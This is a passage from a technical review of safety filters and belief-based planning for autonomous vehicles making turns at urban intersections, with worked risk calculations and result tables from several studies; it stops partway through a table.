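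A small omission from the model can push the real risk past the threshold. Suppose the model leaves out the one driver in 1,000 who speeds up when the ego vehicle pulls out, and one in five of these encounters ends in a crash. These drivers add 0.0002 to the risk of every turn, twice what the threshold allows. Bouton and colleagues acknowledge that the model must be conservative for the result to hold on a real road. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, write that the validity of such results depends only on the quality of the model. They present this as an advantage of model checking, but in city traffic a good enough model is the hardest condition to meet.

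One response is to use a range of probabilities instead of a single estimate. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates such ranges from recorded data and tests every action against the worst case within them. If the data put the probability of successfully entering a gap between 0.9998 and 0.99999, this filter would use 0.9998 and block the action. More data narrow the range, but they help only with behaviour that the model can represent.

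### Keeping account of the risk already taken

Jansen and colleagues developed their probabilistic shield at about the same time as Bouton and colleagues, but they compare each action with the safest one available instead of using a fixed threshold. With the parameter δ set to 0.5, the shield permits actions with up to twice the lowest achievable risk. If the safest action has a risk of 2%, it permits one with 3% and blocks one with 5%. The rule always leaves at least one action, which helps when every option is dangerous. However, it doesn't limit the total risk over a series of actions, a problem that researchers on probabilistic shielding have known about for some time. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues warn that the approach may violate safety in practice.

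One method gives the vehicle a risk budget and makes the remaining budget part of the state. With each action, the policy also chooses a budget for each possible next state. The probability-weighted average of these budgets must not exceed the current budget, and no state may receive less than the lowest risk achievable from it. A collision counts as a risk of 1.

In the two-state example, a car with no gap might have a budget of 0.0001, and the lowest achievable risk in each state is 0.00005. If the car waits, the policy could assign 0.00005 to the state without a gap and 0.00015 to the state with one, since the average is 0.0001. In the earlier case of edging forward, where the car can otherwise finish without risk, the same budget would allow one move at a risk of just under 0.0001 but not a second. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that the total risk stays within the initial budget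 during and after training, provided the model's safety-related probabilities are correct.

*RECREG* (2026) divides the risk over time instead. It assumes a backup policy that meets the overall limit from the start. Before the learner takes an action it has chosen, the filter checks that this action followed by the backup policy stays within that step's share of the risk. If the shares add up to no more than ε, the probability of staying safe is at least 1 − ε. Dividing a total risk of 0.0001 equally over 100 steps gives 0.000001 per step. An engineer could apply this to the left turn by raising the per-step threshold from 0.9999 to 0.999999, although the grid and the traffic model would need to be accurate to that level.

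*ProSh* (2025) uses a risk budget without a known traffic model. A learned network estimates the risk of the backup policy, so the guarantee depends on how accurate that estimate is. The paper's theoretical results also focus on environments without randomness, which makes them hard to apply to pedestrians.

No method of accounting for risk completely removes the conflict between safety and freedom of action. In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove that a filter can't always keep total risk below a limit and also leave every safe policy alone. In a driving version of their argument, a car comes from the left in half of all turns and from the right in the other half. Either way, the ego vehicle can wait at no risk or squeeze through at a risk of 0.0002. A policy that squeezes through only when the car comes from the left has a total risk of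 0.0001, which is within the limit, and the same is true of a policy that does so only when the car comes from the right. A policy that squeezes through in both cases has a total risk of 0.0002, which exceeds the limit, but a filter that leaves both safe policies alone must allow it too.

When a car comes from the left and the policy proposes to squeeze through, the proposed action does not show what the policy would have done if the car had come from the right. A filter that permits the move on both sides therefore lets through a policy that squeezes through on both and is too risky, while a filter that blocks it on one side interferes with a safe policy that squeezes through only on that side. This conflict disappears only when the permitted risk is zero.

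Fixed thresholds are still used. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* states that its test ignores past risk. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a filter that looks a fixed number of steps ahead. The vehicle may still reach a state in which no action is safe enough, as the paper notes, and the filter then permits actions nearly as safe as the safest one. Fixed thresholds are simple and need no memory, but an engineer who uses one should treat it as an adjustable setting and should measure the total risk separately.

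### Always having a verified way to stop

Another kind of filter, which does not use probabilities, permits an action only if the vehicle could follow it with an emergency manoeuvre that avoids a collision whatever the other vehicles do within stated limits. Krasowski, Zhang and Althoff built such a filter for city intersections in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving using Invariably Safe Braking Sets* (2022).

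An invariably safe braking set contains the positions and speeds in a lane at which a vehicle is within the speed limit and far enough behind every vehicle ahead to stop in time, even if that vehicle brakes as hard as it can. For each action, a planner computes 0.4 seconds of driving followed by an emergency manoeuvre, which is either to brake fully to a standstill or to accelerate out of the intersection and then brake. The whole trajectory must stay in the set.

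At an intersection, the filter also finds the areas where the ego vehicle's lane overlaps with lanes that others could use. It calculates the earliest time each other vehicle could arrive there and rejects any trajectory that would have the ego vehicle in the area at or after that time. If no action passes, the ego vehicle carries out the emergency manoeuvre that the filter checked along with the previous action. The vehicle therefore always has an emergency manoeuvre ready, and risk doesn't accumulate over repeated decisions as long as the assumptions hold.

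The method makes the strong assumptions that no vehicle accelerates or brakes at more than 8 m/s² and that the ego vehicle detects every other vehicle exactly, with none hidden. Krasowski and colleagues removed pedestrians and cyclists from the data, left out scenarios that began in an unsafe state, and did not count collisions that other vehicles caused by breaking traffic rules.

They trained and tested the policies on recorded traffic from three locations in Aachen, Germany. A run counted as a success if the vehicle reached its goal in the time available. These are the results on the test scenarios, with collision rates in brackets:

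| Policy | Bendplatz | Frankenburg | Heckstraße |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety check | 65.9% (4.1%) | 44.4% (7.2%) | 75.0% (1.4%) |
| Lane check only | 75.8% (1.9%) | 54.6% (4.6%) | 71.2% (2.4%) |
| Intersection check only | 43.3% (4.5%) | 30.4% (4.9%) | 51.7% (2.4%) |
| Both checks | 29.9% (0.0%) | 25.3% (0.0%) | 28.8% (0.0%) |

With both checks, the ego vehicle caused no collisions but failed to reach its goal in at least seven runs out of ten. The intersection check accounts for most of the drop in the success rate. At two locations, the lane check alone made the policy safer and more successful, which Krasowski and colleagues attribute to learning from fewer and safer actions. The recorded cars probably couldn't slow down for the ego vehicle, so the experiment may overstate how long it would wait in real traffic.

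### Control barrier functions

The filters described so far pick from a short list of actions. A control barrier function is better suited to a policy that outputs a continuous value, such as any acceleration between −4 and +2 m/s². Engineers define a function h of the vehicle's state that is positive when the state is safe and zero at the boundary. The filter then requires

$$\dot{h} \ge -\alpha h$$

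where ḣ is the rate of change of h and α is a positive constant. Far from the boundary, h may fall quickly. Close to it, h may fall only slowly, and at the boundary it may not fall at all. If the policy's action breaks this condition, the filter substitutes the nearest action that satisfies it.

Suppose the ego vehicle should stay at least 1.5 seconds behind the car in front. With a gap d and a speed v, the function is h = d − 1.5v. The gap changes at the speed difference between the two cars, so the condition limits the acceleration to

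$$a \le \frac{(v_{\text{front}} - v) + \alpha h}{1.5}$$

Suppose the ego vehicle drives at 14 m/s, 25 metres behind a car travelling at 12 m/s, with α = 0.5 per second. Then h is 4 metres and the acceleration limit is 0, so if the policy outputs +2 m/s², the filter reduces it to 0. If the gap is 22 metres, h is 1 metre and the filter makes the vehicle brake at 1 m/s².

The guarantee requires an accurate model of the vehicle's motion and brakes strong enough to satisfy the condition. If the front car suddenly slowed to 4 m/s at the 22-metre gap, the formula would require braking at more than 6 m/s², and a vehicle limited to 4 m/s² could not brake that hard. A sound function must be designed with enough margin for such cases.

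Intersections are harder still because the ego vehicle can cross safely in front of an approaching car or behind it, but not in between, and a single smooth function describes that choice badly. Krasowski and colleagues cite earlier work that used barrier functions for motorway driving, but say that finding suitable ones for city driving is not trivial.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

A 2016 paper by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues left safety to a planner with fixed constraints. In 2017 they published a set of such constraints, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Under RSS, a careful driver must keep a safe distance, respect others' right of way without insisting on their own, and make the prescribed response when a situation becomes dangerous. A car that follows these rules should not cause a crash, though it may still be hit.

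For two cars in the same lane, the minimum distance is

$$d_{\min} = v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_r} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}$$

or zero if the result is negative. The rear car drives at speed v_r and needs a response time ρ. In the worst case it accelerates at a during that time and then brakes at b_r, the weakest braking that it commits to. The front car drives at v_f and brakes at up to b_f.

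For example, two cars might be travelling at 14 m/s, or about 50 km/h, with a response time of half a second. Under the left turn's limits, the rear car may accelerate at 2 m/s² during the response time and then brakes at 4 m/s², while the front car can brake at 8 m/s². The rear car covers 7.25 metres before it brakes and 28.1 metres while braking, and the front car stops in 12.25 metres. The rear car must therefore stay about 23 metres behind. If it also braked at 8 m/s², about 9 metres would be enough.

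The braking values therefore matter as much as the formula. A company that assumes strong brakes and a dry road can follow closely and still comply with the rule, but the same distance might be far too short on a wet road.

Yan, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving*, apply a similar stopping-distance rule on motorways. They assume that the rear car keeps a constant speed during the response time, which would shorten the distance to about 19 metres with the numbers above. Their system uses the rule in its reward and to select which of up to 11 deep Q-networks control the car. It reads the positions of other vehicles directly from the simulator, so its results don't show how the rule would perform with real sensors.

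At an intersection, what RSS requires of a car depends on who has priority. A car with priority may generally count on others to obey traffic rules, so it does not have to wait for every driver who could physically reach its path. It must still try to avoid a crash if someone visibly fails to give way.

### Are filters too cautious?

With the filter of Bouton and colleagues, the turn involving a car and a pedestrian took about 28% longer than with plain learning, but a third less time than with the hand-written rule. That delay is modest given that the filter removed nearly one collision in every hundred turns. With the braking sets of Krasowski and colleagues, however, the vehicle mostly stopped at a fourth location, a more complex junction, and couldn't reach its goal, so they excluded that location.

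Krasowski and colleagues attribute the low success rate mainly to conservative settings, which the guarantee requires under their present assumptions. They expect traffic rules to help, since a filter that accounts for a stop sign need not treat the car facing it as a threat. They also propose better emergency manoeuvres and more precise predictions of where other road users could go. The ablation results partly support their explanation, because the lane check reduced performance only a little, while the intersection check reduced it a lot. But a vehicle that relies on traffic rules is exposed to drivers who break them, so its designers need evidence of how often people run stop signs at that kind of intersection.

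Better accounting of risk is another way to reduce caution. Heck and colleagues compared several filters on four small models, none of them about driving. They applied each filter to a policy trained without regard to safety and limited total risk to 20%. In the table, the strict filter permits only actions that don't raise the lowest achievable risk. The fixed-margin filter allows a set increase in that risk at each step. The history-based filter starts strict and gradually permits more actions, each time checking first that the riskiest policy it would allow stays within the limit.

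| Model | Risk with no filter | Strict: actions permitted | Fixed margin: risk, actions permitted | History-based: risk, actions permitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery corridor | 12.5% | 2.0% | 12.5%, 73.5% | 12.5%, 93.6% |
| Power management | 47.9% | 77.1% | 47.9%, 100% | 6.2%, 87.0% |
| Drone delivery, smaller | 24.0% | 20.7% | 24.0%, 100% | 16.0%, 53.8% |
| Drone delivery, larger | 91.2% | 16.0% | 13.9%, 91.5% | 19.7%, 73.3% |

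The fixed margin broke the limit in two of the four models, where it allowed every action. The history-based filter stayed within the limit in all four and allowed far more actions than the strict filter. But on the larger drone model, the fixed margin happened to be safer and less restrictive, so history-based accounting isn't better in every case.

A limit of 20% is 2,000 times the left turn's limit of 0.01%, and the history-based filter's advantage shrinks as the limit tightens. At 1%, it permitted 79.0% of actions in power management, compared with 77.1% for the strict filter. In the smaller drone model it permitted 21.4%, compared with 20.7%, and in the larger one the two filters did not differ. At 0.01%, the history-based filter would probably permit very few additional actions. Computation is a further obstacle. The history-based filter handled at least 700 queries a second, far more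 than the ten that the left turn needs, but the largest model had 87,000 states and the left turn has 23 million.

In city driving, changing the assumptions about other road users could probably reduce unnecessary waiting more than changing the accounting could. A filter that allows for every physically possible movement will often keep the car waiting at the side road. If the filter instead assumes that drivers will give way, the car can turn, but its safety depends on how reliably they do so.

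## Accounting for hidden road users and sensor error

An action filter checks each action against the positions and speeds of other road users. A real vehicle has only estimates of these, and it may have none for a car hidden behind a bus. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova, 2026) lists three collisions between October 2023 and April 2024 in which another vehicle blocked a driverless Waymo car's view. In San Francisco, a city bus hid a passenger car in one collision, and a delivery truck hid a cyclist in another. In Phoenix, an SUV hid a vehicle turning left. The collisions caused only minor injuries, and the crash reports do not assign blame.

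### Errors in what the vehicle observes

In the left-turn simulation of Bouton and colleagues, the sensors misplace road users by about half a metre, and their speed measurements have an error with a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s in the tests. The sensors miss one visible road user in ten, detect nobody behind a building, and report a road user 10% of the time when nobody is visible.

For a distant car, the speed error matters more than the position error. If the car is 40 metres away and travelling at 10 m/s, a position error of half a metre changes its estimated arrival time by 0.05 seconds, while a speed error of half a metre per second changes it by about 0.2 seconds.

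Repeated measurements reduce most of these errors. If misses are independent, the sensors miss the same pedestrian three times in a row only once in 1,000 attempts. Real misses are probably not independent, because whatever made a pedestrian hard to detect, such as dark clothing, is still there a tenth of a second later. The simulation also assumes that every detection is matched to the correct road user. Repeated measurements do not help with occlusion if the vehicle is stationary, because they give no further information about what is behind the building.

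Bayes' rule shows the difference. Suppose the vehicle gives a probability of 0.3 to a car being at a certain spot on the main street, and the sensors report nothing. If the spot is in plain view, they would miss a car there with probability 0.1 and correctly report nothing on an empty street with probability 0.9. The new probability is

$$\Pr(\text{car} \mid \text{no detection}) = \frac{0.3 \times 0.1}{0.3 \times 0.1 + 0.7 \times 0.9} \approx 0.05$$

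If a building blocks the view, the sensors are equally likely to report nothing whether or not a car is there, so the probability of a car being there stays at 0.3. It can also rise with time. If a car has a 1% chance of entering the hidden stretch in each 0.1-second step, a stretch that was certainly empty has a 2% chance of containing a car after 0.2 seconds and a 20% chance after 2.2 seconds, assuming no car has had time to leave.

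### Five networks in place of a particle filter

A particle filter is a standard way to maintain such a belief. It keeps many guesses, called particles, about where the hidden car might be. At each step, it moves every particle according to a traffic model, gives more weight to those that fit the new observation, and replaces unlikely particles with copies of likely ones. The share of particles in a place then approximates the probability that the car is there.

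Bouton and colleagues used five recurrent neural networks instead. A recurrent network carries a set of numbers from one step to the next, so its output can depend on a car that disappeared three seconds ago. At each step, each network takes sixteen numbers that describe the observed ego vehicle, car, pedestrian and obstacle, and returns ten numbers that give the estimated states of the car and pedestrian and the probability that each is present.

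The training data were 3,000 simulated trajectories of 40 seconds each, or about 33 hours of driving, with an obstacle placed at random beside the road. The simulator provides the hidden road users' true positions, so training could reduce the squared error between each network's estimates and these positions. The five networks began with different random weights and trained on different portions of the data.

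As a result, they give different answers when the observations leave room for doubt, and the policy treats the five answers as five possible states of the world, much like five particles. In one example, the estimates differed while an obstacle hid a car, and the probability of presence rose as time passed. Once the car came into view, the estimates converged. (Ensembles can also measure how far to trust a policy's own value estimates, which is a separate use.)

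The spread of the five networks' answers is an imperfect substitute for the real probabilities because nothing in the training makes the two match. A network trained on squared error learns to predict an average. If a car is equally likely to be 10 or 50 metres away, all five networks may therefore predict 30 metres, where the car cannot be.

Bouton and colleagues acknowledge that a standard particle filter could have worked, since they had written the simulator and knew its traffic model. They chose networks because these might learn things that are hard to specify by hand, such as how often cars appear on a particular street or how hard drivers brake for a pedestrian. In *Utility Decomposition for Planning under Uncertainty for Autonomous Driving*, Bouton (2018) had also expected networks to generalize better than conventional filters. The 2019 experiment could not test this, because the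 networks learned from the known simulator and were not compared with a particle filter. It did show that keeping a belief helps, as the hand-written rule crashed less often with the networks' estimates than with raw detections.

### Choosing an action from a belief

The best policy for a POMDP assigns an action to every possible belief, and there are infinitely many beliefs even when there are only two states. *Occlusion-Aware Contingency Safety-Critical Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes planners of this kind as computationally intractable as the problem grows. Bouton and colleagues use a shortcut called QMDP. It takes the Q-values for a fully observed scene and averages them, weighted by the belief b:

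$$Q(b,a) = \sum_s b(s)\, Q_{\text{MDP}}(s,a)$$

Suppose that going is worth 0.95 if the road is clear and −1 if a car is hidden, because the vehicle would hit it. Waiting is worth 0.90 if the road is clear and 0.85 if a car is hidden.

| Action | Road clear | Car hidden | 20% chance of a hidden car | 2% chance of a hidden car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 0.95 | −1 | 0.56 | 0.911 |
| Wait | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.899 |

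At a probability of 20%, going is worth 0.8 × 0.95 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.56, which is less than waiting, so the vehicle waits. The two actions are equal in value at about 2.6%, so the vehicle goes at 2%.

The action filter is much stricter. Suppose going is always safe on a clear road and always ends in a crash if a car is hidden. If the chance of a hidden car is 2%, the probability of a safe finish, averaged over the belief, is 0.98. With a safety threshold of 0.9999, the filter blocks the action until the chance of a hidden car falls below 0.01%.

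QMDP assumes that the vehicle will observe the true state perfectly at the next step, whatever it does now, so it assigns no value to moving for a better view. Suppose the vehicle could also creep forward a metre to see past the building. Creeping is worth 0.88 if the road is clear and 0.83 if a car is hidden, slightly less than waiting because the vehicle's front would stick out into the street. At a 20% chance of a hidden car, creeping is worth 0.87 under QMDP and waiting is worth 0.89, so the vehicle waits.

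But the vehicle gets no new information by waiting, so the calculation comes out the same at the next step and the vehicle keeps waiting. The true value of waiting is therefore close to 0, because the vehicle never finishes the turn, while the true value of creeping is about 0.87.

Bouton and colleagues argue that their policy needs no incentive to gather information, since the vehicle sees more as it moves towards its goal. This argument holds if creeping forward is worthwhile even without the better view. For example, if creeping were worth 0.905 on a clear road and 0.85 with a hidden car, QMDP would give it a value of 0.894 and select it over waiting. The argument fails where a better view requires a detour or a delay, such as when the vehicle must hang back behind a bus to see around it.

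### The gap in the guarantee

In computing the filter's safety probabilities, Bouton and colleagues also assumed that the vehicle knows every position and speed exactly. A value of 0.9999 for an action means that a driver who sees everything from then on could finish the turn with that probability.

Suppose an action takes the vehicle to the middle of the main street while a car is approaching out of sight. The vehicle must stop if the car is coming from the left and speed up if it is coming from the right. A driver who could see the car would be safe in both cases, so the action gets a safety probability near 1 in each, and the average over the belief is also near 1. But the actual vehicle cannot see the car, so if the two directions are equally likely, it chooses the wrong response half the time.

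The guarantee therefore does not cover a vehicle with a blocked view, even if its belief is exactly right. Errors in the belief add to the risk. In simulation, the filtered policies had no collisions in 10,000 runs, even with sensor noise and occlusion. This test result is encouraging but does not restore the guarantee. Bouton's later thesis, *Safe and scalable planning under uncertainty for autonomous driving*, introduced a method for computing safety probabilities in partially observed scenes.

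### Inferring what others intend

Sensors cannot measure intentions either. In the 2019 system, the belief covers only physical states such as position and speed, and the traffic model represents everything else about other drivers as random variation. Other POMDP planners add a hidden variable for each road user, such as whether a driver will give way, and infer it from their movement.

For example, the ego vehicle might start with a probability of 0.5 that an oncoming driver will give way. Suppose 80% of drivers who intend to give way slow down within the next half second, and 10% of other drivers do. If the car slows down, the probability rises to 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.05), or about 0.89. The ego vehicle can then begin its turn earlier than a worst-case rule would allow. But if drivers often slow down for other reasons, such as a pedestrian further along, the 10% figure is too low and the ego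 vehicle will overestimate the chance that the driver will give way.

Bouton noted in 2018 that most POMDP planners for driving handled intentions or occlusion, but rarely both. One obstacle to handling both is computation. Allowing two possible intentions each for the car and the pedestrian would increase the number of states in the left-turn problem from 23 million to 92 million.

The planner in *Towards Intelligible Human-Robot Interaction* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026) accounts for both hidden road users and sensor error in the case of one pedestrian behind one obstacle. It uses a particle filter in which each particle represents either no pedestrian or a pedestrian at a particular position. When comparing manoeuvres, the planner simulates an abrupt change of behaviour in 30% of the particles, with the hypothetical pedestrian surging forward, turning back or freezing. Unlike QMDP, it also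 rewards manoeuvres that would help establish whether a pedestrian is there. In simulation, the vehicle moved to improve its view.

The evaluation compared the planner with three alternatives over 600 simulated runs. The pedestrians hesitated, sped up suddenly, turned back, stopped in the road or rushed out from behind the obstacle.

| Policy | Collisions | Average time in successful runs |
|---|---|---|
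| Reacts only to visible pedestrians | 82.2% | 6.5 s |
| Slows to a fixed speed near the obstacle | 41.3% | 7.8 s |
| Reinforcement learning (PPO with a recurrent network) | 27.5% | 4.2 s |
| Belief-based planner | 5.3% | 8.7 s |

The learned policy had a memory but no explicit belief. It took nearly the same path whenever the pedestrian appeared, which worked every time with pedestrians who rushed out but often failed with the others. Memory alone did not produce careful driving here, though one learned policy isn't enough to show that reinforcement learning can't solve the problem.

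The planner's crash rate depends heavily on its initial estimate of the probability that a pedestrian is present. It crashed in 5.3% of runs when this estimate was 0.8, in 29.3% when it was 0.2, and in 75% when it was 0. Every run contained a pedestrian, so the test favored high estimates and did not measure the delay from slowing down when no one was there. If one parked bus in a hundred hides someone about to cross, the accurate initial estimate is 0.01, and the planner would probably hit most of those pedestrians unless its designers made it weigh collisions more heavily.

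### Planning for everyone who could be there

Some planners avoid this dependence on a starting probability by tracking every position that a hidden road user could occupy. Earlier observations shrink this set, because a hidden car can't be somewhere it could have reached only by crossing a stretch of road that the vehicle saw was empty. *Worst-Case Hidden-Vehicle Trajectory Search in Spatiotemporal Occlusion Regions* (Tan, Lei and Ukkusuri, 2026) measured this effect in eight scenes from Waymo's recorded traffic. Extending the memory from 1 earlier frame to 20 ruled out about 18% of the possible hidden vehicles and pedestrians on average. The method treats visible space with no detection as empty, so if the sensors missed a pedestrian there, it could wrongly rule that pedestrian out.

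Nyberg and colleagues use such sets in a planner that looks several steps ahead. It picks the plan that is most efficient if nobody appears, but at each step it requires an emergency manoeuvre that would be safe wherever a hidden, law-abiding road user might be.

The new planner was tested on a single lane that goes over a crest, where the view shrinks from 50 metres to 15. The vehicle starts at 14 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s² after a delay of 0.2 seconds, so it needs about 22 metres to stop. To stop within 15 metres, it must slow to about 11 m/s. A planner that ignored hidden cars could not stop for a stationary car behind the crest. Adding a safety filter prevented the collision, but the vehicle braked hard even when the road was empty. The new planner slowed smoothly in advance because it accounted for how little it would see later. The test covers one lane and assumes perfect detection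 of everything in view, so it provides little evidence about how the planner would perform at a city intersection.

Wang, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Driving in Occluded Environments*, accept a small risk instead of preparing for every possibility. They use simulation to estimate Ψ, the probability of avoiding pedestrians over the next 10 seconds, from what the vehicle can observe. The controller then applies a condition much like that of a control barrier function, with ε as the accepted risk:

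$$\frac{d\Psi}{dt} \ge -\alpha\,\big(\Psi - (1-\epsilon)\big)$$

When Ψ falls below 1 − ε, the controller must choose an acceleration that raises it. In the CARLA simulator, Wang and colleagues sent pedestrians out from behind a parked truck at random times. They varied the ego vehicle's starting distance and speed and ran 50 trials per setting. For each setting, they reported the share of trials without a collision and the average travel time.

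| Controller | 180 m, 2 m/s | 120 m, 6 m/s | 60 m, 2 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability limit | 98%, 26.9 s | 98%, 23.5 s | 100%, 11.2 s |
| Brakes whenever any risk exists | 100%, 55.5 s | 98%, 31.4 s | 98%, 22.6 s |
| Plans for the worst-case pedestrian | 94%, 38.3 s | 90%, 29.2 s | 82%, 27.5 s |
| TransFuser, a learned driving system | 53%, 33.8 s | 70%, 19.1 s | 80%, 8.3 s |

The worst-case planner collided despite its caution, which Wang and colleagues attribute to an inaccurate model of the ego vehicle's motion. The probability limit saved a lot of time compared with the cautious controllers, but the accepted risk was 5% or 10% per crossing, at least 500 times the left turn's 0.01%. Fifty trials are also too few to confirm even the 5% limit, since one collision in 50 is consistent with a true rate of up to about 11%. The pedestrians walked at a constant 1 m/s, so the experiment barely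 tested how the method handles uncertain intentions.

### Teaching end-to-end systems about hidden road users

*BeyondSight* (Papais, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that in nuScenes, a widely used collection of recorded drives, the sensors cannot observe about 30% of road users at any given moment. Standard training for end-to-end systems removes these road users from the labels, so a network learns to stop tracking a pedestrian who walks behind a van.

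Papais and colleagues filled in the missing positions from what the sensors recorded before and after each gap. They also changed an existing driving network so that it carries its estimate of each road user forward when the cameras provide no new evidence. Both changes were necessary. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the detection score for hidden road users was 0 with the main network changes and the standard labels, 0.021 with the new labels alone, and 0.249 with the complete system.

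The effect on driving is less certain. In 600 situations where a hidden road user came near the planned path, the collision rate fell from 0.163% to 0.08%, a difference of only a few predicted collisions. These tests compared plans with recordings, so the plans could not change what happened next. The filled-in labels also assume fairly steady motion, which excludes a pedestrian who stops or turns back behind the van. And the system remembers only road users it has already seen, so it can't account for a car that has been behind the building all along.

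Recordings contain too few examples of road users whom the vehicle has never seen. Jia, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Learning A Unified Risk Map for Autonomous Driving in Partially Observable Environments*, therefore generated artificial but close to realistic encounters in which a hidden vehicle heads for the ego vehicle. They used these to train a network to predict how risky each part of a lane is, and the planner penalizes speed in the risky parts. They report that, on Waymo's recorded traffic, the minimum time to collision improved by 0.78 times and the average by 1.67 times over an earlier method that accounts for occlusion. Driving more slowly can by itself increase the time to collision, so these gains don't show whether the network identified the right places to slow down.

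## Dividing a crowded scene into smaller problems

The filter and the policy for the left turn were designed for one car and one pedestrian, but a busy junction has more of both. The filter's grid already has about 23 million states. Adding a second car, which has 793 possible states, and a second pedestrian, which has 145, would multiply that number by about 115,000, to about 2.7 trillion.

The filter needs a probability for each of the four accelerations in every state. At four bytes per number, the table for one car and one pedestrian takes less than 400 megabytes, but the table for two of each would take more than 40 terabytes. Treating the two cars as interchangeable, and the two pedestrians likewise, would shrink the larger table to about a quarter of its size, which is still far too large to compute by sweeping over it repeatedly.

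A neural network needs no table, but the left-turn network takes exactly twelve numbers as input, four for each of three road users. Adding a road user means building a larger network and training it on many more combinations. Scene decomposition avoids both problems by splitting the scene into parts small enough for the existing table and network to handle, then combining the answers.

### Scoring every group

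The 2019 system by Bouton and colleagues forms every possible group of one car, one pedestrian and one obstacle. It includes an extra car and an extra pedestrian, each with the value "absent", to represent road users the sensors have not detected. A scene with three cars, two pedestrians and one building therefore gives 4 × 3 × 1 = 12 groups.

For each group, the program looks up the safety probability P of every action and computes its Q-value. It then keeps the worst score that each action receives in any group:

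$$P(b,a) = \min_i P(b_i,a), \qquad Q(b,a) = \min_i Q(b_i,a)$$

Here b is the belief about the whole scene, and b_i is the part that concerns group i. The filter and the policy then use the combined values as they would those for a single group. A pedestrian at the far end of the street poses little risk whatever the ego vehicle does, so groups that include that pedestrian rarely determine the minimum.

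Earlier work on aircraft collision avoidance scored each threat separately. Bouton and colleagues put a car and a pedestrian in the same group because the two affect each other.

The number of groups is the number of cars times the number of pedestrians times the number of obstacles. With one pedestrian, the program could choose an action within the 0.1-second time step for up to about seven cars. If the computing time depends only on the number of groups, a scene with four cars and four pedestrians would take too long. Bouton and colleagues suggest scoring the groups in parallel or lengthening the time step to as much as 0.5 seconds, during which a car at 8 m/s travels 4 metres. Newer hardware would raise the limit, but the number of groups would still grow quickly in a scene with many cars and many pedestrians.

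### Adding the scores or keeping the worst

Taking the minimum is one form of utility fusion, which combines the values from several small problems into one value for the whole. Another is adding the values. If three cars are near the junction, the program scores going and waiting against each car separately, then combines the three scores for each action.

| Action | Car 1 | Car 2 | Car 3 | Sum | Minimum |
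|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| Wait | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 0.6 |

The ego vehicle pulls out in front of car 3 when the scores are summed, but waits when the minimum is used. Without car 2, the sum would also favour waiting, by 1.2 to 1.0, so the presence of a harmless car down the street leads to a probable crash. This happens because every score includes the reward for finishing the turn, and the sum counts that reward once per car although the vehicle finishes only once.

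The minimum has a different weakness in that it does not account for the number of dangers. If an action has a safety probability of 0.99992 with respect to each of ten pedestrians, the minimum is 0.99992 and the action passes the threshold of 0.9999. But if the ten risks are independent, the probability of hitting nobody is 0.99992¹⁰, or about 0.9992, which makes the risk eight times the limit.

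### Learning what the combination misses

In *Decomposition Methods with Deep Corrections for Reinforcement Learning*, Bouton, Julian and colleagues (2018) tested both rules at a crosswalk where an obstacle hides part of the view. The ego vehicle approaches at 6 to 8 m/s and may meet up to ten pedestrians. It receives a reward of 1 for getting past the crosswalk, −1 for a collision and 0 if it takes longer than 20 seconds.

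The undivided network receives the position and speed of the car and all ten pedestrians, which makes 22 numbers for each of the last four observations. The decomposed version uses a network trained to avoid a single pedestrian, applies it to each pedestrian and combines the scores.

Neither the sum nor the minimum gives the true value of an action, so Bouton and colleagues also trained a second network to supply the difference:

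$$Q^*(s,a) \approx Q_{\text{lo}}(s,a) + \delta(s,a;\theta)$$

Q_lo is the combined score, which stays fixed, and δ is the output of the correction network, which takes the whole scene as input. Training is ordinary Q-learning except that it adjusts only δ. Suppose the combined score for accelerating is 0.8, δ is still close to 0, and accelerating leads to a collision with a reward of −1. The estimate was about 1.8 too high, so training lowers δ for that scene. It also lowers δ for similar scenes, because a network computes it. Where the combined score is already right, δ only has to be zero, which is much easier to learn than the full value.

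Each method had a million steps of experience for training. For the corrected policies, half of these steps went to training the single-pedestrian network and half to training the correction. Bouton and colleagues trained many policies with different amounts of random exploration and tested each in 1,000 simulated runs. For each method, the table gives the average crossing time of the fastest policy that had no collisions.

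| Method | Without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| Undivided network | 10.70 s | – |
| Sum | 10.06 s | 9.84 s |
| Minimum | 9.65 s | 8.38 s |

The corrected minimum was 22% faster than the undivided network. The minimum policy had sometimes braked after the car was past the crosswalk, and the correction fixed this too.

These times probably make every method look somewhat better than it is, because choosing the fastest of many policies that did not crash in 1,000 runs favours those that were lucky. The comparison also depends on the accepted collision rate, and at some other rates the uncorrected sum was no better than the undivided network.

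Another experiment varied the amount of training. With little training, the corrected policies clearly beat the undivided network, but with more, all the methods approached the best achievable result. In this task, decomposition mainly reduced the amount of training needed, so an engineer with a fast simulator would gain less from it.

The correction network also takes the whole scene as input, so Bouton and colleagues had to cap the number of pedestrians at ten, a kind of limit that decomposition had removed. They offer no guarantee that the correction converges, and the 2019 left-turn system does not use it. Adding a learned correction to the filter's safety probability would be worse, because the result would no longer be a probability calculated from the traffic model.

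### The full system in five scenarios

The 2019 study compared the complete system, with belief networks, filter, learned policy and scene decomposition, with four simpler policies. Three used the time-to-collision rule, one with raw sensor detections, one with the belief networks and one with the action filter. The fourth was a plain reinforcement learning policy with a collision penalty of −1, which used the belief networks but no filter. Bouton and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations and measured collisions and steps to the goal.

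| Scenario | Sensors | Main result |
|---|---|---|
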